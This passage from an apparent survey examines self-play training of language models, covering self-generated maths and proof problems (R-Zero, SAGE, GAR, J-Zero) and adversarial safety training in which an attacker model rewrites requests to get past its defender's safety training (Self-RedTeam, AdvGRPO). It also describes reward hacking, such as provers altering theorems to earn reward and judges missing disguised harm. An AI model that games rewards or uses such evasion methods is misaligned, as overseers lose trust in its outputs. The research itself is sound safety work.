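The experiments also lack a run in which the challenger writes queries but is never trained. In eva, uniform rewriting served as a similar control and accounted for most of the gain. Without such a run, the results can't show whether the learner benefited from a challenger trained to find its weaknesses or only from practice on many new queries.

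## R-Zero, SAGE and GAR: a model sets itself problems to solve

Unlike most of the instructions in Language Self-Play, mathematics and programming problems usually have a correct answer, but a problem invented by a model comes without an answer key. To decide which answers are correct, R-Zero uses the learner's most common answer, SAGE requires the challenger to solve its own problem, and GAR has a proof checker test every solution.

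### R-Zero: the majority answer becomes the label

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same base model, a model that has had no post-training. One copy becomes the challenger and the other the learner, each with its own weights. Every iteration has five stages:

1. The challenger writes mathematics problems, and the learner answers each one ten times.
2. The challenger trains for five GRPO steps, with the highest reward for problems on which half of the answers agree.
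3. The challenger writes 8,000 new problems, and the learner again answers each one ten times.
4. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label. R-Zero keeps the problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. The learner trains on these problems for 15 GRPO steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The challenger's reward is

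$$r = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5| - \text{repetition}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The repetition penalty is the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded problems. If five of ten answers agree but a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of the problem, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

$p$ measures only agreement among the learner's answers, although Huang and colleagues call it the learner's accuracy. If the learner gives the same wrong answer all ten times, $p$ is 1. It can't fall below 0.1, because the most common answer must appear at least once in ten.

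They compared R-Zero with a version whose challenger is never trained, and with Absolute Zero, an earlier system that writes coding problems and checks the answers by running the code. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero, untrained challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
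| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 |

As with eva, much of the gain comes even without choosing challenges cleverly. The untrained challenger accounts for a third of the improvement in the 4-billion-parameter model and two thirds in the 8-billion-parameter one.

The 4B model's average on three general-reasoning tests also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2, even though the challenger wrote only mathematics problems. Without the filter in stage 4, that average reached only 26.7. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average by more than three points.

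### SAGE: the challenger has to solve the problem too

R-Zero's challenger also writes an answer to each problem, but R-Zero doesn't use it as the label. Chen and colleagues made a similar choice in their self-questioning system, reasoning that a proposer's solution is no more trustworthy than a solver's.

*SAGE* (Self-play Adversarial Games for Enhancement) checks the challenger's answer before using it. The challenger writes a problem and predicts the solution, then a second instance of the model tries the problem independently. The challenger earns a positive reward only if its answer is right and the opponent's is wrong. One version of the game uses Python programs, which are run to get the correct answer, and the other uses mathematics problems, with an external language model grading the answers.

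Alice in asymmetric self-play also had to complete her own tasks, and doing so proved that they were possible. A written answer has to be checked, so correctness in SAGE depends on the Python interpreter or the external judge. If the judge accepts a wrong answer from the challenger and rejects a correct one from the opponent, the challenger is rewarded for a problem that trains the learner to make a mistake.

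The kind of problem that SAGE encourages depends on how much better the challenger is at its own problems. Suppose the reward is 1, the challenger is right with probability $s$, the learner is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The expected reward is

$$s(1 - p).$$

If the two are equally good at the problem, then $s = p$ and the reward is $p(1-p)$, the same quantity as the learning signal in GRPO. This is highest when each solves the problem half the time. But a challenger can gain an advantage by starting from the answer, for example by multiplying 83 by 97 and asking for the prime factors of 8,051. If $s$ is close to 1, the reward is close to $1 - p$, and the challenger does best with problems the learner never solves. Factorising the product of two enormous primes is a valid problem with a known answer, but the learner would learn nothing from it.

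The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The largest gains were 10% on MATH (competition problems), 8% on MBPP (short Python tasks) and 6% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Training on either code or mathematics also improved performance on the other.

In an ablation, removing the opponent while still rewarding verified answers cut the improvement by 40–70%. This is better evidence that adversarial pressure helps than the small differences found with MATE and eva.

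*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design. The challenger supplies a problem with a reference solution, and a separate verifier checks the pair. The learner's failures add to the challenger's reward only if the verifier accepts. Without that condition, a challenger can earn rewards for problems that are hard only because they leave out necessary information. (A different system, also called *SAGE* (2026), adds a planner and a critic to the two roles, and starts from a small set of problems with automatic checks.)

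### GAR: a proof checker decides

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, avoid relying on a model's judgment of answers by training on formal proofs. They use Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, whose checker tests every step of a proof. Each iteration works as follows:

1. GAR draws pairs of problems from a repository of 793,243 existing statements.
2. The challenger, called the statement fuser, combines each pair into one harder problem, written in English. It produces 1,024 of these.
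3. Another model translates each problem into Lean, and the Lean compiler rejects translations with errors in their syntax.
4. The learner, called the prover, writes 16 proofs of each theorem, and Lean checks them.
5. Both models train on the results.

The challenger works in English because models of this size have a limited understanding of formal languages. When they combine formal statements directly, the results often fail to compile.

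If $p$ is the share of the 16 proofs that pass, the challenger's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} (1-p)(1-m) & \text{if } p > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the share of attempts in which the learner changes the theorem. If four of 16 proofs pass and eight attempts change the theorem, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The learner trains only on theorems with a pass rate above zero and no higher than 50%.

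The factor $1-m$ is there because a learner can cheat by replacing a theorem with an easier one. Without penalties for this, the share of altered statements rose from 43% to 74% during training. Wang and colleagues halve the learner's reward for a proof if it altered the statement, rather than forbidding changes completely, because they wanted to preserve the learner's ability to correct itself.

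GAR improved two strong provers. A theorem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds:

| Prover and benchmark | Before | After | Extra theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, MiniF2F | 70.5% | 74.2% | 9 of 244 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, MiniF2F | 77.9% | 80.3% | 6 of 244 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, ProofNet | 22.6% | 25.8% | 6 of 186 |

MiniF2F consists mainly of competition problems, and ProofNet of theorems from undergraduate textbooks. The gains are consistent but small in absolute terms.

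The evidence is clearer that the challenger's problems grew harder. The original Goedel prover's success rate on new problems fell from 29% to 8% over five rounds, while the trained prover's fell only to 22%.

Lean checks that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem has the same meaning as the English problem. A mistranslated theorem might assume that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2. Anything follows from this contradiction, so the theorem is true but useless. This is a milder failure than a wrong majority vote, because the learner practises a valid proof instead of learning a false answer.

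GAR is also a borderline case of a model challenging itself, because the challenger and the prover start from different models and the problems are derived from a large existing collection. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies the same principle to programming in Rust. The model proposes its own programming tasks, and formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, replaces the usual handful of tests. Performance rose smoothly with more generated questions and more iterations.

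### What each reward encourages

These systems define difficulty differently, so their challengers aim for different problems. The table shows the reward at five pass rates, ignoring penalties for repetition or altered theorems:

| Challenger's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure opposition: $1-p$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GAR: $1-p$, but 0 if every attempt fails | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
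| Chen and colleagues: 1 for mixed results | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R-Zero: $1-2\lvert p-0.5\rvert$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a model that sets problems is rewarded only for making the solver fail, it gets the highest reward for impossible problems, as the maze challengers did. GAR and Absolute Zero address this by giving no reward when every attempt fails, which is simpler than using regret.

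That leaves a sharp edge. One success in 16 earns 0.94 and none earns nothing, so a challenger that aims too close to zero will often miss. If the learner's true chance of proving a theorem is $q$, all 16 attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^{16}$, and the expected reward is

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^{16}.$$

The challenger's expected reward is highest, at 0.78, when $q$ is about 17%. It then has only about a 5% chance of earning nothing. Sampling more proofs would move the best value of $q$ closer to zero.

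Chen and colleagues' reward excludes problems at both extremes of difficulty, but it is the same for a hard problem as for a fairly easy one. R-Zero's reward favors a particular difficulty, and it is the same for a pass rate of 25% as for one of 75%. GAR's reward is three times as large at 25% as at 75%.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) combines several of these ideas. The challenger gets a reward of $1-p$, but nothing for problems that the learner never solves or for the easiest 30% of each batch. The system multiplies this reward by a quality score from a copy of the starting model. The score is higher for clearly stated problems that relate to a known problem the learner hasn't solved.

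### Two meanings of a 50% pass rate

A pass rate of 50% can mean that a problem is at the edge of the learner's ability. Suppose a counting problem has a special case that the learner accounts for in half of its attempts. The problem is useful because training can reinforce those attempts.

But the learner's answers may also split because the question is ambiguous. If the problem is "What comes next in 1, 2, 4?", half the answers might be 8, because each number doubles, and half might be 7, because the differences are 1, 2 and 3. R-Zero gives the challenger the maximum reward for this problem, and majority voting makes whichever answer happens to be slightly more common the label. The learner then trains to prefer that answer, even though the other is equally valid.

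Huang and colleagues argue that their filter removes many ambiguous problems, because very low agreement among answers is often a sign of ambiguity. That is plausible when a badly written problem produces ten different answers. But if a problem has two natural readings, agreement will be near 50%, in the middle of the range that the filter keeps.

A clever challenger could even produce such problems deliberately, such as whether the number of grains of sand on a particular beach is odd or even, which the learner could only guess. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable challenger can earn rewards based on pass rate in ways that teach the learner nothing useful. The paper recommends grounding the problems in material from outside the game. Checking answers by running code or with Lean settles which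 answer is correct, but it doesn't ensure that the problem is worth learning.

*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses that second difficulty by rewarding the challenger for tasks that move the learner's weights in a reference direction. This direction is the change that would make correct solutions to 32 mathematics problems more likely. The method therefore needs a little information from outside the loop, namely trusted solutions to those problems. In coding self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 58.4, compared with 56.9 for Absolute Zero's reward and 55.0 when training used only the learner's objective. The 55.0 comes from a single run and the others from three.

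### R-Zero's labels get worse

Harder problems make majority voting less reliable, and R-Zero's challenger is supposed to make the problems harder. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-4B-Base by comparing the majority labels with answers from GPT-4o in one test and from Gemini in another:

| | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matching GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
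| Labels matching Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Learner's mathematics average | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The two tests differ by 8 to 14 points, and neither reference model is perfect, so the true accuracy is uncertain. (The paper also gives two slightly different averages for step 45, this one and the 49.9 in the earlier comparison.) But both tests show the same trend. The problems did become harder, since a fixed version of the learner matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the problems from the first iteration and 47% of those from the third.

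Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 18, and the learner's ten answers are five 12s, three 18s and two others. The challenger earns the maximum reward, and the wrong answer, 12, becomes the label. If the learner produces a similar mix of answers in training, GRPO will make 12 more likely and 18 less likely.

The learner kept improving until about half of its labels were wrong, as judged by Gemini. Its average score then fell by about 2.5 points but stayed almost 4 points above where it started. Smaller models peaked earlier, the 0.6-billion-parameter model at step 15 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model at step 30.

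Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the only cause. They point out that the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4B model did not decline until only 49% were correct. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the labels from each model's best step. If the labels at the next step caused the decline, the figures are 53% for the smallest model, 52% for the 1.7B model and 42% for the 4B model.

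Even so, no single threshold for label accuracy fits both models, since the 1.7B model lost about two points with 52% of its labels correct, while the 4B model gained slightly with 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on its own output may also make a model's problems less varied and amplify its biases. Repeating the training with corrected labels from the later iterations would help to separate these effects from those of wrong labels.

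The labels were worse when one network acted as both challenger and learner. Their accuracy fell from 63% at step 15 to 34% at step 60, and performance peaked at step 15. Huang and colleagues think a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

R-Zero may be most useful as preparation for ordinary training. After training on a labelled mathematics dataset, the 4B model scored 51.3 if it had first gone through R-Zero, compared with 49.0 without it.

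### A little human data

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried to slow this decline with a small number of human examples. Their method, R-Few, samples 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

In R-Few, the challenger sees between zero and five randomly chosen human examples before writing a problem. The learner trains on both the human examples and the challenger's problems, keeping only those of medium difficulty and giving the human examples extra weight. The challenger's reward has the same form as R-Zero's. The paper also describes a bonus for resembling the human examples, but neither the reward formula nor the algorithm includes it, so it is unclear whether the experiments used it.

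These are the averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the 8B model, R-Few narrowly beats General-Reasoner, which used 20 times as much human data. But the whole lead comes from one benchmark, the AMC mathematics competition, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight benchmarks, General-Reasoner is ahead by 0.1 points on average. With the 4B model, General-Reasoner is clearly better.

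SPICE also brings in outside material, by basing its problems on documents. It scored 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model, which is better than R-Few on the smaller model and worse on the larger. Yu and colleagues took these figures from SPICE's own report and did not rerun the method.

They also found that R-Few's problems drifted less, keeping roughly the same length and variety. A measure of variety in R-Zero's wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered only because the problems became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs of words. Both systems' problems became harder, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of the added difficulty in R-Zero to length rather than deeper reasoning.

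Most of R-Few's lead over R-Zero seems to require a trained challenger. With an untrained one, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6. The ablations don't include a learner trained only on the 11,600 human examples, so they can't show how much those examples would have helped without self-play. R-Few still uses majority votes to label its own problems. Human examples may keep the problems varied and realistic, but they can't correct a wrong vote on a new problem.

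### J-Zero: training the judge as well

Majority voting doesn't work for a request such as "Write a resignation email", because no two answers will match. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use a reward model as the judge, as Language Self-Play does, but they train it alongside the challenger and the learner. They argue that a frozen judge limits how far the learner can improve, because the judge's scores stop being a useful guide once the learner's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart.

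The challenger's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the learner's answers, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. J-Zero then has the challenger write a larger pool of tasks and trains the learner on those where the judge's scores vary most. Suppose four answers to one task all score 0.1, and four answers to another score 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Before penalties, the first task earns the challenger 0.9 and the second earns 0.5, but J-Zero would discard the first and keep the second. This filter keeps many impossible tasks out of the learner's training, but the challenger is still rewarded for writing them.

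The judge learns from pairs of answers. J-Zero decides which answer in a pair is better from how the model produced it, without asking the judge:

- **Role pairs** prefer the learner's answer to the challenger's answer to the same task, since only the learner trains to answer well.
- **Amplification pairs** prefer an answer assembled from smaller parts to the learner's direct answer. The challenger splits the task into three to five subtasks, the learner answers each, and the challenger combines the results.

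If $J(y^+)$ is the judge's score for the supposedly better answer and $J(y^-)$ its score for the other, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(J(y^+) - J(y^-))}}.$$

When the answer labeled as preferred already scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the label is backwards, that answer scores one point lower and the loss is 1.31. A wrong label on a pair the judge had ranked correctly therefore affects training more than a correct label would.

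Each iteration trains the challenger for 5 steps, the learner for 15 and the judge for 8. The table shows each method's best checkpoint with Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero's came from the second iteration, after which it declined, and J-Zero's from the tenth:

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
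| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Because R-Zero has no reward model, the fairest comparison is with the frozen-judge version. That version achieved more than 80% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Training the judge added the rest and let the scores keep rising for all ten iterations, whereas they levelled off after about three with a frozen judge.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, improved much less. Its score on open-ended tasks rose from 17.0 to 17.3. Some of the large gains with Qwen may therefore come from teaching a base model to follow instructions.

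Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge's ability sets a ceiling. When Chu and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family, the score on open-ended tasks rose to 22.3, or to 19.6 with the smaller judge frozen. The smaller judge did do worse on checkable tasks.

### Does anything outside the loop keep the judge accurate?

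J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data. During J-Zero's training, the judge learns only from pairs that the challenger and learner produce, and no external source corrects it. "Zero data" therefore describes only what J-Zero adds, and doesn't count the preference data used to train the original reward model.

Chu and colleagues tested those pairs by using Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which answer was better. Its judgments matched 88% of the role pairs in the first iteration and about 66% later on, as the tasks became harder for both models. Amplification splits a task into parts, which helps only if the learner can handle them. Agreement on the amplification pairs was only 21% in the first iteration and stayed below half until the fourth, after which it rose to 70–80%.

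Training uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Averaging the two figures for the first iteration gives about 55%, so the labels overall were only slightly better than chance. Chu and colleagues say that the judge always had a usable signal, because one kind of pair was reliable at every stage. But in the early iterations, most pairs of the other kind were labeled in the wrong order.

Despite this, the judge's score on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose slightly from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This matters because a learner can easily exploit a judge that rewards style over substance.

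The judge may have stayed accurate partly because training changed it so little. It was trained on only 512 pairs per iteration, 64 per step, with a low learning rate. Ten iterations of this are weak evidence of what would happen over a hundred.

Claude's verdicts and the RM-Bench scores were used only for measurement, not to train the judge. If the amplification pairs had never become reliable, J-Zero would have kept training the judge to prefer the worse answers, because no step in the loop compares the labels with an outside judgment.

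## Self-RedTeam: a model attacks and defends itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model writes requests meant to get past its own safety training and also responds to them. The paper calls the challenger the attacker and the learner the defender. Unlike a learner in mathematics, which should always try to answer, the defender should refuse some requests. This makes the correct response easy to specify, but it also lets the defender win easily by refusing everything.

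### One training round

The seeds for the attacks come from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of prompts for safety training. Half of the seeds ask for something harmful. The others look similar but are harmless, like a question about how to kill a Python process. A round works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise but stay harmful, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
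2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and responds to it.
3. A judge, the classifier WildGuard-7B, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
4. The algorithm turns these three labels into a reward for each role and updates the shared weights on both roles' outputs.

Both roles reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The rest go straight to the defender, so it also trains on unmodified requests.

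### The rewards

The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing correctly, which means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It loses the same amounts for getting either wrong. The attacker's rewards from the exchange are the exact opposite. If both rewards have a size of 1, the totals are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
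| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that always tells the two kinds apart averages 2. The harmless seeds are essential because refusing everything would be a perfect strategy if every request were harmful.

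The second row shows a weakness of this scheme. When someone asks for help with something dangerous, the best response may be to steer them towards a safer alternative without explicitly refusing, but that earns a lower reward than a flat refusal.

The attacker also earns a "faithfulness" reward if the judge's label for the rewritten request matches the seed's. This reward, the system's validity constraint, stops the attacker from turning harmless seeds into harmful requests, which would unbalance the defender's training data. But it depends only on whether the request is harmful, so the attacker can change the topic completely and still earn it. Both roles also earn a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

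Because one network learns from two opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise each role's advantages separately, which they found critical. This gives a rare successful attack more influence on training. Suppose the attacker succeeds once in four rounds, with rewards of 2, −2, −2 and −2, and the defender gets the same rewards with opposite signs. Pooling all eight rewards would give every win an advantage of +1 and every loss −1. Separate normalisation gives the attacker's one win +1.73 and each of the defender's three wins only +0.58.

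### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of this game. If $y_A$ is the attacker's request, $y_D$ the defender's response and $r$ the judge's score, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(y_A, y_D)]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two roles' policies. The theorem has four premises:

1. An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe one scores at least 0.
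2. The defender can refuse any request, and a refusal always counts as safe.
3. The attacker can send any request.
4. The two roles are at a Nash equilibrium, so neither could do better by changing its policy alone.

The conclusion is that the defender responds safely to every possible request, including ones the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe response to some request. An attacker that sent only that request would hold the score to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't improve on its current policy, so the current score must already be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything. That contradicts the fourth premise, so no such request exists.

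The argument is valid if the defender always gives the same response to a given request. But language models usually sample their responses, and then the argument shows only that the average score on each request is at least 0. Suppose there are two possible requests. The best score on the first is 0, for a refusal, and a safe, helpful answer to the second scores 0.5. The attacker always sends the first, and the defender always refuses it. If the defender received the second, it would give an unsafe answer a third of the time and the helpful one otherwise, for an average score of 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to the second request, and the defender would gain nothing by changing its response to a request it never receives, so this is an equilibrium even though the defender's answers to the second request are sometimes unsafe.

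Nor does the theorem promise a useful model. In the same example, a defender that refuses both requests is also at equilibrium.

The actual rewards try to prevent this by penalising refusals of harmless requests. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender may not refuse harmless requests, and claim that the theorem still applies word for word. But the proof depends on the defender being able to refuse everything, which the new rule forbids. The proof could be repaired by having the defender fall back on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones safely. However, this assumes that the defender can tell the two apart, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

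### When the judge errs

In the theorem, "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful response, the defender can still give that kind of response at equilibrium. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so neither role has an incentive to expose the mistake.

The judge can also misclassify the request, for example by labelling a well-disguised harmful request as harmless. With rewards of size 1, a harmful answer then earns the defender −1 for the harm and +1 for not refusing, a total of 0. A refusal also earns 0, so the defender has no incentive to refuse. The attacker loses its faithfulness reward because the label no longer matches the seed. Training therefore discourages disguises that fool the judge, even though the defender may most need to train on those.

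There is decent evidence that the defender did more than learn WildGuard's quirks. When other judges scored new attacks on the trained models, the attacks still succeeded less often. Training with Qwen3Guard, a newer judge, improved eight of 11 safety scores for a 7-billion-parameter model, even though WildGuard was still among the judges used for testing. Only the two scores for answering harmless requests got worse, by about a point or less.

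### When the attacker is limited

The third premise is the least realistic. The proof assumes the attacker can switch to any request, but the actual attacker rewrites a given seed in one message, and a penalty discourages text to which the starting model assigns very low probability. The theorem covers only the attacks this attacker can produce. That set serves as a perturbation budget, but no one has specified its limits.

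Self-RedTeam's training does not cover attacks spread over several messages. In one test, another system planned such attacks for 50 harmful behaviours. After Self-RedTeam training, their success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model, differences of four and five behaviours. The training helped more against attacks that repeatedly refine a single message. Their success rate roughly halved on the 3B and 14B models and fell by 39% on the 7B model.

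### When training stops early

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one. A version of the argument still holds near an equilibrium. If neither role could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy, the attacker can't lower the score on any request below $-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and safe responses scoring 0, at most 10% of the responses to any request would be unsafe.

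But measuring $\varepsilon$ would require finding the best possible attacker, which is the original problem. The defender's record against its own attacker is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues point out that the defender's responses were harmless nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, and suggest that it was close to the safe region the theory predicts. Yet 37% of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak succeeded against their 14B model. Either the attacker had stopped well short of its best policy, or it could not have produced the requests that succeeded.

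Sharing weights creates another gap between the theory and the training. At an equilibrium, neither role can do better by changing its policy while the other's stays fixed, but in Self-RedTeam every update changes both policies.

### Are the attacks more diverse?

Once an attacker trained against a fixed defender finds a tactic that works, it will keep earning rewards for repeating that tactic. If the defender also learns, the tactic eventually stops working and the attacker has to find another.

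The experiments support this. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics:

| | Self-play | Fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy of tactics, $H$ | 2.20 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Effective number of tactics, $2^H$ | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The effective number is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. On a separate measure based on the attacks' meaning, self-play's attacks were 17.8% more diverse. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also became less faithful to its seeds, keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless only about 60% of the time.

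However, an opponent that learns isn't enough by itself to make attacks more diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, it produced less diverse attacks than the fixed-defender method.

The paper's claim that the attacks are novel is weaker. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. The main text compares a perplexity of 24.7 for Self-RedTeam's attacks with 8.6 for those from fixed-defender training. But according to the appendix, the 8.6 is for attacks from the untrained model, which would naturally be predictable to the model that wrote them. The comparison shows that training changed the attacks, but it doesn't show whether self-play finds more novel attacks than training against a fixed defender.

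### Is the defender more robust?

To test the defender, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both methods also trained on the model's own ordinary answers, to preserve its conversational ability. The first four columns show how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, and the fifth shows how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful:

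| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

These test attacks come from outside the training loop, so the improvement over the untrained model is evidence of generalisation. The advantage over fixed prompts is less consistent. On the 3B and 7B Qwen models and on Llama-3.1-8B, self-play was again better on WildJailbreak, by 4 to 12 points. On HarmBench and DAN, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other, and self-play was worse in five of the six comparisons. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds, although from a different part of the collection.

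The baseline is weak. It appears to have trained only on the plain seeds, since according to the appendix only the methods with an active attacker used rewriting. If so, its defender was never trained on disguised requests. Self-play also had 50% more training examples. The gap may therefore come from training on disguised requests of any kind. A defender trained on rewrites from a frozen attacker would show how much the attacker's learning adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

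The headline claim of reductions of "up to 95%" seems to come from plain harmful requests to the Llama model, only 6.3% of which succeeded before training.

### General ability and refusals

Self-play hardly affected knowledge and reasoning. The 14B model scored 78.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, both before and after training. The models got worse at following precise instructions, however. On IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, the 14B model's score fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, and the other three models lost between 6 and 9 points. Training on fixed prompts caused similar losses, so the adversarial game is probably not the cause.

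Self-play made the 14B model worse at conversation unless it included the extra training on ordinary answers. Without that training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With it, the win rate was 38.1%. Llama's win rate fell even with the extra training, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

The value of hidden reasoning depends on the model. On the 14B model, self-play without hidden reasoning or the extra conversational training was safer than the full method on all four tests in the table (30.8% on WildJailbreak, for example) and almost as good at conversation. It answered slightly fewer harmless requests, 94.8% instead of 96.9%. On Llama, the same version answered only 52.8% of harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

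Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal representations, and it led to much worse excessive refusal. It made Llama very hard to attack, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

### One network or two?

Sharing weights saves memory, and Liu and colleagues argue that it lets a model correct its own blind spots. But with shared weights, training the defender to refuse can also make the attacker refuse to attack. The Llama attacker refused to rewrite about 25% of its seeds, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or fewer, so the problem depends heavily on the starting model.

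*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warned of this failure and proposed AdvGame, which trains two separate models. The paper also argues that the game isn't zero-sum, because the two roles' goals aren't perfectly opposed. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains two models, updating each while the other stays frozen. Its attacker is first trained on a collection of existing attacks, because an untrained attacker is too weak to give the defender useful practice.

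### AdvGRPO: alternating updates

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design in AdvGRPO, which trains two models, an attacker and a defender, with GRPO. The attacker first trains against a frozen GPT-4.1. It then trains against a Qwen2.5-7B defender, and the two take turns learning for ten steps each.

GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It scores each response from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attacker's main reward is

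$$R = \frac{a(c + d)}{200}$$

and on harmful requests the defender earns $1 - R$. If the scores are 9, 8 and 6, the attacker earns 9 × 14 / 200 = 0.63 and the defender 0.37. A refusal has an $a$ near zero, so the defender earns almost 1. On harmless requests, which make up half of the defender's training, it earns more for relevant and detailed answers. Refusing everything would therefore cost it most of that reward.

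The first stage keeps the defender from winning too easily. Deflecting weak attacks is much easier than finding strong ones, and if every attack fails, GRPO gives the defender almost no learning signal.

The results for the 7B defender were good, though uneven. The first four columns again show attack success, and the last shows how often the model answered the harmless questions in XSTest:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
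|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
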